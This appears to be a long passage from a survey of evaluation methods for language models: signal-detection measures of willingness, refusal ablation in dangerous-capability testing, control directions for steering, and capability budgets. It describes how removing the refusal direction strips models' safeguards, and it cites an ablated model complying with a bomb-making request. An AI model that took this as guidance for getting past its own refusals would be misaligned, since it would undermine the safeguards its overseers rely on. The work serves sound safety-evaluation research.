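τ(original) = τ(evidence) + b

τ(reversed) = τ(evidence) − b

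The average of the two measurements is the threshold on the evidence, and half the difference is the word preference b. Qwen3.5 27B's apparent strong reluctance under the original wording, a crossing point of 3.07, came entirely from a preference for No (b = 3.24). Its threshold on the evidence was slightly below zero, at −0.17. Four of the 16 models tested followed this pattern, and the other 12 were still reluctant after the correction.

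The same check makes the distillation result less impressive. The distilled Qwen3 8B approved tools 30 percentage points more often under the original wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings, so much of what it had learned was to say Yes. To see whether it had learned anything else, the team trained a second version on outputs from a copy whose only change was a higher score for Yes, and compared the two on benchmarks without a Yes answer. The version trained on steered outputs shifted further towards acting, but the Yes-only version shifted between half and three-quarters as far. For Gemma 3 12B, the Yes-only version did not shift on those benchmarks.

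Even a well-measured fall in d′ does not prove that a model has lost information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, before and after assistant training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could read the answer from the models' activations, but the models' own answers were poor and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A bias towards one answer can't produce a sensitivity below chance, so the threshold alone can't explain these reversed rankings. Assistant training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average. An evaluator who finds a lower d′ under steering could train a similar classifier on the steered activations. If it succeeds, the information is still there, though the model may be unable to use it.

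Willingness and ability are hardest to separate in tasks with no yes-or-no structure. Some of these tasks can be turned into two-way decisions, but the result depends on which options the evaluator offers. On When2Call, JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a criterion of −1.15 when it could only approve or reject a tool call, and 0.02 when it could also choose to ask the user a question. Its apparent bias toward approving calls came largely from having no option to ask. Counting each kind of response separately avoids this problem. But in a eulogy or a long conversation about a divorce, there may be no moments at which acting is simply right or wrong. In that case there are no hits or false alarms to count, so d′ and c are undefined.

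## What refusal ablation does to measured ability

A refusal doesn't show what the model would otherwise have answered. This is a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, in which evaluators test what a model could do itself or enable someone else to do, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens scores zero, whether it knows all the answers or none.

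*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions and found that the share of questions they answered varied by more than 90 percentage points. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) accounts for refusals by multiplying the share of dangerous questions a model answers by its accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy scores 0.04 if it answers 5% of the questions and 0.76 if it answers 95%. On biology questions, most of the unmodified models scored below 0.05. After the researchers removed the safeguards, scores rose with model size.

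*The Safety Gap Toolkit* can report both numbers because it tests models with and without their safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish both kinds of result. For this purpose, some developers have "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with all requests. Anthropic, for example, tested several helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its development. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* calls such models important for evaluating dangerous capabilities, because safety-trained models often refuse the questions. An outside evaluator of an open model usually has no helpful-only version and may use refusal ablation instead.

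An evaluator who ablates refusal before measuring a model's ability assumes that ablation removes the disposition to refuse and leaves competence unchanged. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, though it is plausible because ablation deletes only one of the thousands of components in the activations.

### The 2024 result and the TruthfulQA exception

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on 13 chat models before and after ablation. Excluding TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The table shows the changes on three of the tests in percentage points.

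| Test | Average change | Largest fall | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | 2.0 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | 6.3 | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | 5.9 | 13 of 13 |

An evaluator who relied on the average would have badly misjudged Qwen 7B, the one model with a sizeable loss. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%, a relative drop of 13%, and it also had the largest fall on MMLU.

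TruthfulQA was a clear exception, because every model did worse on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss. When given a TruthfulQA question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B replied that the government does not lie about this and that no conclusive evidence supports the idea. The ablated model also said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic.

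The ablated model stated the relevant fact, so it had not lost it. It had become less disposed to reject the question's premise, and TruthfulQA gives marks for rejecting false premises. The fall in its score is therefore weak evidence about whether ablation damaged its knowledge. Arditi and colleagues add that TruthfulQA scores also fell when earlier researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning. If two different methods lower the same score, the lost disposition is a more likely cause than a flaw specific to ablation.

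One example can't show that this explains the whole loss. An evaluator could compare the questions about conspiracies and stereotypes with more neutral ones, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. If the ablated models did worse only on the first group, the explanation would be much stronger. The evaluator could also ask directly whether there is conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships, so that the model could answer correctly without challenging the user.

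### Two later results that seem to conflict

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found larger losses. They ablated refusal in four open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They tested each model on hard but harmless questions from AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (mixed reasoning problems). Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score.

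AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solved 15 before ablation and 13 afterwards would lose 13% of its score, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because if ablation had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least ten of the 12 scores would fall only about 2% of the time.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that removing the refusal direction caused almost no loss in measured ability. They gave 1,000 MMLU questions to six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, testing each model unmodified, with the refusal direction removed, and with a random direction removed as a control. The table gives each unmodified model's percentage of correct answers, then the change in percentage points after each removal.

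| Model | Unmodified score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The largest change was a fall of 2.1 points on Qwen3 32B. This is a relative loss of 2.8%, well below most of the relative losses Yamaguchi and colleagues report. Removing a random direction from the same model changed its score by only 0.1 points, so the loss may be specific to refusal, but it amounts to 21 questions on one of six models.

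### Why the results differ

The tests required very different amounts of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues limited each answer to four tokens and took the first A, B, C or D as the model's choice, so the models could not work anything out in writing. Small differences in accuracy per step compound over long reasoning. If an unmodified model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and an ablated one 99%, they differ by half a percentage point on a one-step question. On a 50-step problem in which any mistake makes the answer wrong, the unmodified model would succeed 78% of the time and the ablated one 61%, a relative loss of 22%. The small average loss on GSM8K fits this account, because its problems are short.

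Ablated reasoning models also leave more responses unfinished. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on requests all four models normally refuse, the version of ablation used in the capability tests raised the share of unfinished responses by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. That increase is too small to explain a 30% loss, although it could be larger on long mathematics problems.

How the researchers found the refusal direction matters too. For their capability tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a direction averaged over the models' chains of thought. A chain of thought that ends in refusal probably differs in many ways from one that ends in an answer. For instance, the first may contain more discussion of rules and the second more planning of the steps of a solution. Removing the average difference could therefore remove something the model uses for planning.

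The team also extracted a direction from the end of the prompt, before the reasoning starts, which was generally not very similar to the chain-of-thought direction. On GPT-OSS 20B, ablating the end-of-prompt direction left 40% of responses unfinished, compared with 4% for the chain-of-thought direction. On the other three models, the end-of-prompt direction left slightly fewer unfinished. The choice of direction can therefore greatly change how much damage ablation does, but neither direction is consistently safer. The team reports capability scores for only one of the two directions, without a random-direction control.

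Arditi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues chose their directions partly for how little they changed the model's other behaviour, so small side effects are partly a result of that selection. On Gemma 3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues found no direction that met their limit on such changes, and concluded that the one they used removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusal. Yet the model's MMLU score barely changed, which suggests that a test scored on four answer tokens can miss substantial changes.

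The test may also measure more than knowledge, as Qwen3 14B's lower score than the smaller Qwen3 8B even before ablation suggests. Some of the larger model's errors may have come from not starting its response with a letter.

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 8B appears in both studies. In one, its MMLU score rose by 0.7 points. In the other, 10 of the 12 scores fell, so at least one of Qwen3 8B's three scores must have fallen. The same model can evidently lose ability on one test but not on another. Model type may still matter indirectly, since a reasoning model writes more text and so has more chances to make a mistake.

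Long reasoning seems the best explanation so far, but the studies differed in both the task and the direction they ablated. An evaluator could separate the two by ablating each of the two refusal directions and a random one in Qwen3 8B, and each time asking the same questions with and without room to reason. If the score fell only when the model reasoned at length, whichever refusal direction was ablated, the task would be responsible.

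### Whether ablation removes only refusal

The discussion so far has treated refusal as a single disposition. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks the model could not do, and requests in which the user treated the model as a person.

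The team computed a separate direction for each category and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though a few pairs were close to 0. Ablating the safety direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, but models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories had a far broader effect, reversing 70% to 87% of refusals on a combined test.

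Some refusals may therefore survive ablation. Suppose an ablated model replies to a hard laboratory question with "I don't have enough information to answer". The question may omit necessary information, the model may lack the knowledge to answer it, or the model may be refusing through a mechanism that ablation left intact. An evaluator who assumes that ablation removed all refusals will count the reply as a lack of knowledge.

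Ablation may also remove more than the model's unwillingness to answer. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. A model that no longer recognizes danger might comply more readily, but it might also be worse at spotting the hazardous step in a laboratory procedure. Broader ablation increases this risk. For example, a model that no longer asks for missing information, as a good chemist would ask for a missing temperature, has lost part of its competence.

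Researchers who say they "removed only refusal" need to show that the ablated model no longer declines for any reason that matters to the test, and that its performance on other tasks is unchanged. A low refusal rate on harmful requests does not establish either of these.

### Why success is better evidence than failure

If an ablated model answers dangerous questions correctly more often than guessing would explain, the original model almost certainly had the knowledge, since deleting a component of the activations can't add it. The same result after fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because the training examples may contain some of the answers.

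Failure is much harder to interpret. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an ablated Gemma 7B complied with a request for bomb-making instructions by giving a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, a largely harmless mixture. The model may never have learned anything more dangerous. Ablation may have damaged its ability to recall or organise what it had learned. Or some of its tendency to refuse may have survived ablation and led it to give a harmless answer.

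Yamaguchi and colleagues' results on harmful requests have the same ambiguity. They chose 24 requests that all four models normally refused and scored the responses after ablation from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Ablating the chain-of-thought direction gave average scores from 0.50 for Qwen3 8B to 0.89 for a DeepSeek model. An average of 0.50 could mean that the model refused half the time, or that it always complied but gave mediocre answers.

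An ablated model's score is therefore best read as a rough minimum for what the original model knows. A high score is a reason for concern, but a low one is weak evidence of safety, especially when the safety case depends on the model lacking the ability.

### Checking with harmless questions

To find out how much ability the ablation itself has cost, the evaluator can use harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. They should be in the same subject and format, need about as much reasoning, and be about as hard. The intact model answers these freely, so the evaluator can compare its accuracy with the ablated model's:

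L = (H₀ − H₁) / H₀

Here H₀ is the intact model's accuracy on the harmless questions, H₁ is the ablated model's, and L is the share of accuracy lost. If the ablated model's accuracy on the dangerous questions is D, the intact model would have scored roughly D / (1 − L) on them if it had not refused.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that could answer at least 50% of a set of dangerous questions, all of which require written answers. The ablated model answers 45% correctly, which is below the threshold. On matched harmless questions, the intact model scores 80% and the ablated model 68%, so L is 1 − 68/80 = 0.15. The corrected estimate for the dangerous questions is therefore 45% / 0.85, or about 53%, which is above the threshold.

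Matching the difficulty takes care, because the evaluator can't measure how well the intact model does on questions it refuses. The evaluator could have human experts rate both sets or use the scores of other models that answer both. The harmless questions also have to be hard enough for a loss of ability to show.

The evaluator must also check that the intact model answers freely. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) includes 61 routine biology tasks alongside more dangerous ones. The provider's safety filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Most models in *BioTIER* answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, but even a few refusals can hide a loss of ability.

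Suppose the intact model refuses ten of 100 harmless questions and gets 72 of the other 90 right. The ablated model answers all 100 and also gets 72 right, but only 65 of those right answers are to the 90 questions that both models answered. The other seven are to questions that the intact model refused. The fair comparison uses only the 90 questions that both answered, on which ablation reduced the number of right answers from 72 to 65, or by about 10%.

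The correction also assumes that a loss on harmless questions carries over to dangerous ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption to study prompts that bypass refusals. It found larger losses on reasoning than on recall, so a check that tests only recall could underestimate the loss on a task that requires planning.

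Ablation may also reduce ability more on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, because it changes the activations more. In the model that Arditi and colleagues examined most closely, harmful requests activated the refusal direction strongly, while harmless ones did not. If the loss is larger on dangerous questions, L would be too small and the corrected score would still be too low.

An evaluator can test for this with a design from *The Jailbreak Tax*, in which Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then bypassed the refusals and compared accuracy with the original model's. For ablation, the evaluator would record a model's accuracy on some mathematics problems, train a copy to refuse them, ablate the copy's refusals and run the same problems again. The ablation would then act on questions that the model was disposed to refuse. However,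 the differences that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal suggest that a newly trained refusal to do mathematics may not work in the same way as one produced by a developer's safety training.

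## When damage is mistaken for a change of disposition

Nguyen and colleagues removed a random direction alongside the refusal direction to check whether a loss of ability was specific to refusal. Scores for the target disposition need the same check, because steering can improve an honesty or sycophancy score merely by disturbing the model.

Suppose an engineer steers a model to be less sycophantic, and the rate at which it agrees with users who are wrong falls from 80% to 50%. The table shows three possible explanations, which the engineer can tell apart only by also measuring how often the model agrees with users who are right.

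| | Agrees with wrong users | Agrees with right users |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 80% | 95% |
| Less sycophantic | 50% | 95% |
| More contrary | 50% | 79% |
| Answering at random | 50% | 50% |

The contrary model disagrees more often, but its sensitivity is unchanged (d′ is still 0.80). Its disposition has changed, though not in the way the engineer intended. The model that answers at random no longer distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong, yet its sycophancy score has improved as much as the others'.

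In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) ran this kind of test on Llama 3 8B, with users stating opposite opinions on each topic. On matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, steering cut agreement by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. But it also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. The unsteered model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so a test with only false claims would have missed the problem. A coherence check would probably have missed it too, since most responses remained valid and responses did not get shorter.

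Steering can also push a model towards a particular word. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and asked the model whether it had detected an "injected thought". After an adjustment for its usual preference for "No", its accuracy reached 97%. However, the same vectors made "Yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "Yes". That shift could not help the model identify which of ten sentences the researchers had steered, yet its best accuracy on that task was 88%, against 10% for guessing.

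Control questions don't always explain an effect away. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a similar intervention raised the probability of "Yes" by up to 39 percentage points on questions about detection, and by less than 0.2 points on questions whose answer is plainly yes or no. But it also moved answers by up to 26 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, so part of the effect may come from a disturbance that mainly affects uncertain answers.

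### Control directions

Control questions show what else a steering vector changes, and control directions show whether a different vector would have changed the target score as much. The table lists four kinds of control direction, from least to most strict.

| Control direction | How researchers make it | What steering rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Pick any direction and give it the steering vector's length | Any push of that length would do |
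| Main activation subspace | Mix, at random, the few directions along which activations vary most | Any push along heavily used directions would do |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the labels on each pair of examples with probability one half, then rebuild the vector | The examples and the recipe produce the effect, whatever the labels |
| Matched disturbance | Rescale a control until it changes unrelated text as much as the steering vector does | Steering wins only because it disturbs the model more |

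Matching by disturbance is a way of setting a control's strength, so researchers can combine it with any of the other three.

Steering with even a random direction can change the target score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards and away from a category labelled "social". At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the score by 7.8 points. Compared with that random direction, the real vector raised the score by 33.9 points one way and lowered it by 24.9 the other. Compared with no steering, the rise would be about 26 points and the fall about 33, which would wrongly suggest that the vector was better at lowering the score than raising it.

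Random directions also account for some of the abstention that Sadeghi and Becker produced by steering towards "unknown". On uncertain mistakes, a random direction matched for disturbance raised abstention by 7, 9 and 1 points in their three models, while the "unknown" vector raised it by 44, 30 and 18. At higher strengths, the random direction also affected uncertain mistakes far more than confident ones, so this selectivity is not unique to the "unknown" vector.

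Random directions are still a lenient comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector and mostly misses the directions along which activations vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that directions drawn to match the variation in real activations changed the model's output more than purely random ones.

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the vector for the correct task had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction of equal length, but three structured comparison directions had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, the correct vector scored 0.82 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.09. An evaluator who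 used only the random control would have called the effect specific in both models.

### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

Researchers usually measure disturbance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. For each word, the researcher takes the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, weights it by the old probability, and adds up the results:

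KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of word w before steering and q(w) is its probability afterwards. If the probabilities don't change, KL is zero. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" 80% and "floor" 20%, and steering changes these to 60% and 40%. KL is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. To compare two directions, researchers average this figure over text unrelated to the target behaviour.

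Two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on this average, because later layers amplify some directions and almost ignore others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give an approximation for small pushes, which for a steering vector v at strength α becomes

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv

where G is a table of numbers describing how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its activations, and vᵀGv is the sensitivity along v. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.2 along one vector and 0.002 along another of the same length. At α = 1, their divergences are 0.1 and 0.001. To disturb the model equally, the researcher would have to push ten times as hard along the less sensitive vector.

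Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length can be unfair, because the random vector may disturb the model more or less than steering does. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2 XL's predictions more than an anger vector of the same length did. A control that disturbs the model more than steering does might move the target score for that reason alone.

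The matching rule can also change the result of an individual test. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an edit meant to make a model switch between "is" and "are". The reference version caused the switch in 175 of 304 cases. The alternative version failed in 11 of those 175 when matched to the reference by total length, and in none when matched by KL. However, on only 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement, so matching by KL is not always best.

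### The SteerCheck audit

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) applied all these controls to a vector meant to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic. It compared the vector's effect on 128 test items with that of 960 control directions, 320 each of the random, main-subspace and shuffled-label kinds. Every direction was scaled to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral text, without looking at its effect on behaviour. The steering vector raised the target score, the model's preference for the less sycophantic of two answers, by 4.23 on average.

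| Control | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat steering | Adjusted p-value | Controls with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues set a significance threshold of p < 0.01 in advance. By that threshold, the steering vector had a significantly larger effect than the random and main-subspace directions, but not than the shuffled ones. The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering effect. An evaluator who compared steering only with the unsteered model would have attributed that quarter to the vector.

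The last column helps explain why the shuffled directions did so well. It gives the share of controls whose cosine similarity with the steering vector was above 0.5, meaning they pointed largely the same way. Suppose a researcher built a steering vector by averaging the differences within 100 pairs of examples, and those differences all pointed in the same direction. If shuffling reversed 45 of them, the other 55 would outweigh them, and the new average would point the same way as the original but be 10% as long. Scaling it up to full strength would recreate the steering vector.

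Real differences are less uniform, so the resemblance is usually partial. Luo and colleagues estimate how widely the cosines will spread around zero as

A = √(mean of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. A is close to 1 when the differences lie mostly along the steering vector. For this vector it was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58, compared with 0.01 for random directions. Collecting more pairs would not fix this. The leftover part along the steering vector gets shorter, but so does the whole shuffled average, and rescaling cancels the change.

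This overlap weakens the comparison because some of the shuffled directions were nearly the same as the steering vector. The four that outperformed it all had cosines with it above 0.8, so their better performance is poor evidence that the steering vector's effect has nothing to do with sycophancy.

The comparison is still a valid statistical test. If the labels made no difference, each pair could equally well have been labelled the other way round, so the real labelling would be one of many equally likely ones. The p-value depends on where the real labelling ranks among them, and this works whichever way the shuffled directions point.

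Across all 960 controls, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of the steering effect, so the exact direction mattered less than one might expect. But the sign mattered, since reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90. This would be unlikely if steering only disrupted the model.

### Positive controls and a failed judge

To check that a genuine effect could pass their strict test, Luo and colleagues ran positive controls, using vectors that made models continue English text in French. These vectors passed against all three kinds of control in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic text, chosen as a harder comparison, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the passes was robust to a slight departure from the assumption that each pair's labels are interchangeable.

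The audit also tested for general contrariness. For each of 64 facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models, each with two ways of scoring answers. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, so they would have counted four successes if they had reported only those prompts. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score when the user was right by more than the limit they had agreed on.

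Free-form answers produced different results from the automatic scores. Three human raters found that steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss when users were right. For Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and could have been due to chance. DeepSeek had failed on both automatic scores, while Qwen had passed on one, so a vector's apparent specificity can depend on how the evaluator collects the answers.

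Luo and colleagues planned to use another model, Gemma 3 27B, to judge the far larger set of responses produced under control directions. They first compared its labels with the human ratings using macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. They required a score of 0.80 out of 1, but Gemma scored 0.56, so they treated its 246,528 labels as exploratory. An error-prone judge could mistake disturbed text for a changed disposition, or miss a real change.

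### A broader test with a clearer result

Raj found much stronger evidence of specificity across four models and seven behaviours. Raj chose 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength under a limit on capability loss, then tested them. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Raj compared each combination with 60 control directions: 20 random ones of equal length, 20 from shuffled labels, and 20 random ones matched by KL on prompts about the other six behaviours.

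| Control | Average effect, by model | Combinations where steering beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, matched by KL | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

Raj's averages and Luo and colleagues' failed comparison can both be right because they test different things. A shuffled direction is as likely to point against the steering vector as with it. If one shuffled direction raises the score by 0.11 and another lowers it by 0.11, their average effect is zero, though each has nearly the full effect. Raj's near-zero averages show that shuffled directions don't consistently increase the behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested whether the steering vector had a larger effect than even the strongest shuffled directions.

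Raj's last column is closer to that question, and the shuffled directions were again the hardest to beat. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering beat nearly all of them in only 17 of 32 combinations. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each combination had only 20 draws.

The studies' results for random directions also seem to conflict. Random directions had almost no average effect in Raj's test, but a quarter of the steering effect in Luo and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted any change the intended way as positive. If a disturbance always raised a score by 0.05, it would count as +0.05 when the aim was to raise the score and −0.05 when the aim was to lower it, so the average would be about zero. Reporting the results for raising and lowering separately would show whether this happened.

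### What control directions cannot show

A vector can beat every control without representing the intended trait. In Luo and colleagues' examples, the less sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so the vector may partly represent saying "No", which would fit the contrariness they found. Shuffling the labels can't detect this, because it swaps "Yes" and "No" along with the trait.

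In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) describes a steering vector with an unwanted effect: it made Qwen3 4B less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. After the model answered a question, a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Steering cut the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Random directions of equal length had no consistent effect, so the change was specific to this vector. The model had to answer immediately, and Lee found that unsteered models correct themselves far more often when they can reason first. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the user offers genuine evidence.

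An intervention can have a specific effect on its target and still reduce competence. Raj's interventions beat their control directions, but those chosen under a three-point limit on losses in other tests lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 10 points on average. Comparing an intervention with control directions helps to explain why the target score moved, but it doesn't measure what else the model lost.

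Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal disturbance on neutral text does not guarantee equal loss on hard problems. A model can predict many of the words in an encyclopedia article easily, while a long calculation may depend on a few close choices between tokens. Two steering directions with the same average KL on the article could therefore harm the calculation by very different amounts.

An evaluator can check this by also running the hard test under the control directions. Suppose steering lowers a mathematics score by 8 points. If matched controls lower it by 7, most of the loss probably comes from disturbing the model in any direction. If they lower it by only 1, the loss is mostly specific to the steering vector, and the evaluator still has to find out whether the model has become worse at mathematics or less inclined to work through the steps.

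## Capability budgets and trade-off curves

Most of the results so far would change at a different steering strength. Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour and does more harm, so one pair of scores reveals little about a method. Suppose that, at its recommended strength, method A makes a model 20 points more honest and lowers its MMLU score by 6 points. Method B adds 8 points of honesty and lowers MMLU by 1, so it looks gentler. An engineer who runs both methods at several strengths might find this:

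| Gain in honesty | MMLU loss with A | MMLU loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 13 |

For the same gain in honesty, A reduces capability at most half as much as B does. B seemed to do less damage only because the methods were compared at their recommended strengths, and B's was lower. The comparison of Auto Steer with prompting has the same weakness.

### Comparing methods fairly

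One solution, already suggested for Auto Steer, is to compare methods' harm at equal effect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and rises when steered output becomes unnatural. At high strengths, two methods that turned the activations by the same angle had very different perplexities, depending on how they changed the activations' length.

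Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, observed that steering draws a model's attention away from the few tokens it most needs for a task. When they removed the parts of the steering vector responsible, steering kept over 95% of its effect, and the loss on other tasks shrank by a factor of five to seven. Weaker steering can explain little of that improvement, so most of the original loss was not necessary to produce the behaviour.

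An evaluator can also set a limit on how much steering may degrade a model's output, then compare how much each method changes the model's behaviour within that limit. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) considers only steering strengths that degrade output by less than 10%. Within that limit, activation steering changed the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about as much as the paper's own method did.

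Plotting effect against harm at every steering strength gives a trade-off curve, which can rank methods differently from a table of best results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) includes a table of each method's largest effect among strengths where outputs score above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and following the prompt. On a test of seven emotions, a method based on principal component analysis beats Panickssery and colleagues' method in the table, but its average curve is well below theirs. Its best strength varies more between emotions, so it gains more from tuning each one separately. The table is more useful to an engineer who will do that tuning, while the curve is more useful to one who wants a single strength for all seven emotions.

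### Choosing a strength within a budget

A capability budget is the largest drop in capability scores an evaluator decides in advance to accept. Raj used budgets to choose steering strengths for seven behaviours in four models, and steered each behaviour both up and down, for a total of 56 cases.

1. **Choose the layer on behaviour alone.** Raj steered at every layer with α at −1 and 1, then tested nine strengths from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the most responsive one. The chosen layer had the largest combined effect in the two directions.
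2. **Set the budget.** Raj tried budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. They applied to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a passage).
3. **Discard strengths that might cost too much.** For each strength, Raj measured the change in accuracy on each test and calculated a lower confidence bound, roughly the worst change that the data leave plausible. A strength stayed in only if the bound was within the budget on all three tests.
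4. **Freeze the choice.** Among the remaining strengths, Raj took the one with the largest effect on behaviour. Zero was always an option, so the procedure could recommend no steering.
5. **Test on new data.** A setting passed if its effect on behaviour was reliably above zero and its lower bounds on fresh capability questions were still within the budget. If it failed, Raj did not choose another.

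The last step guards against settings that did well by chance, as may have happened with activation capping.

Requiring all three tests to pass also matters, because the test with the worst bound varied between models. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models. An evaluator who checked only MMLU could have approved settings that did too much harm to performance on the other two tests.

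The procedure may still miss some good settings. Raj fixed the layer before looking at capability, so a layer with slightly less effect but much less harm would not have reached the third step.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed both tests on new data | Share of nonzero cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
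| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

At the 1-point budget, the procedure recommended no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. It recommended a setting in the other 24, and 23 of those settings still changed behaviour on new data, but only nine stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 11 of the 55 settings exceeded the budget and seven had no reliable effect on behaviour, including three that had both problems. A larger budget permits more capability loss, so the higher pass rates at larger budgets do not mean that those settings were better.

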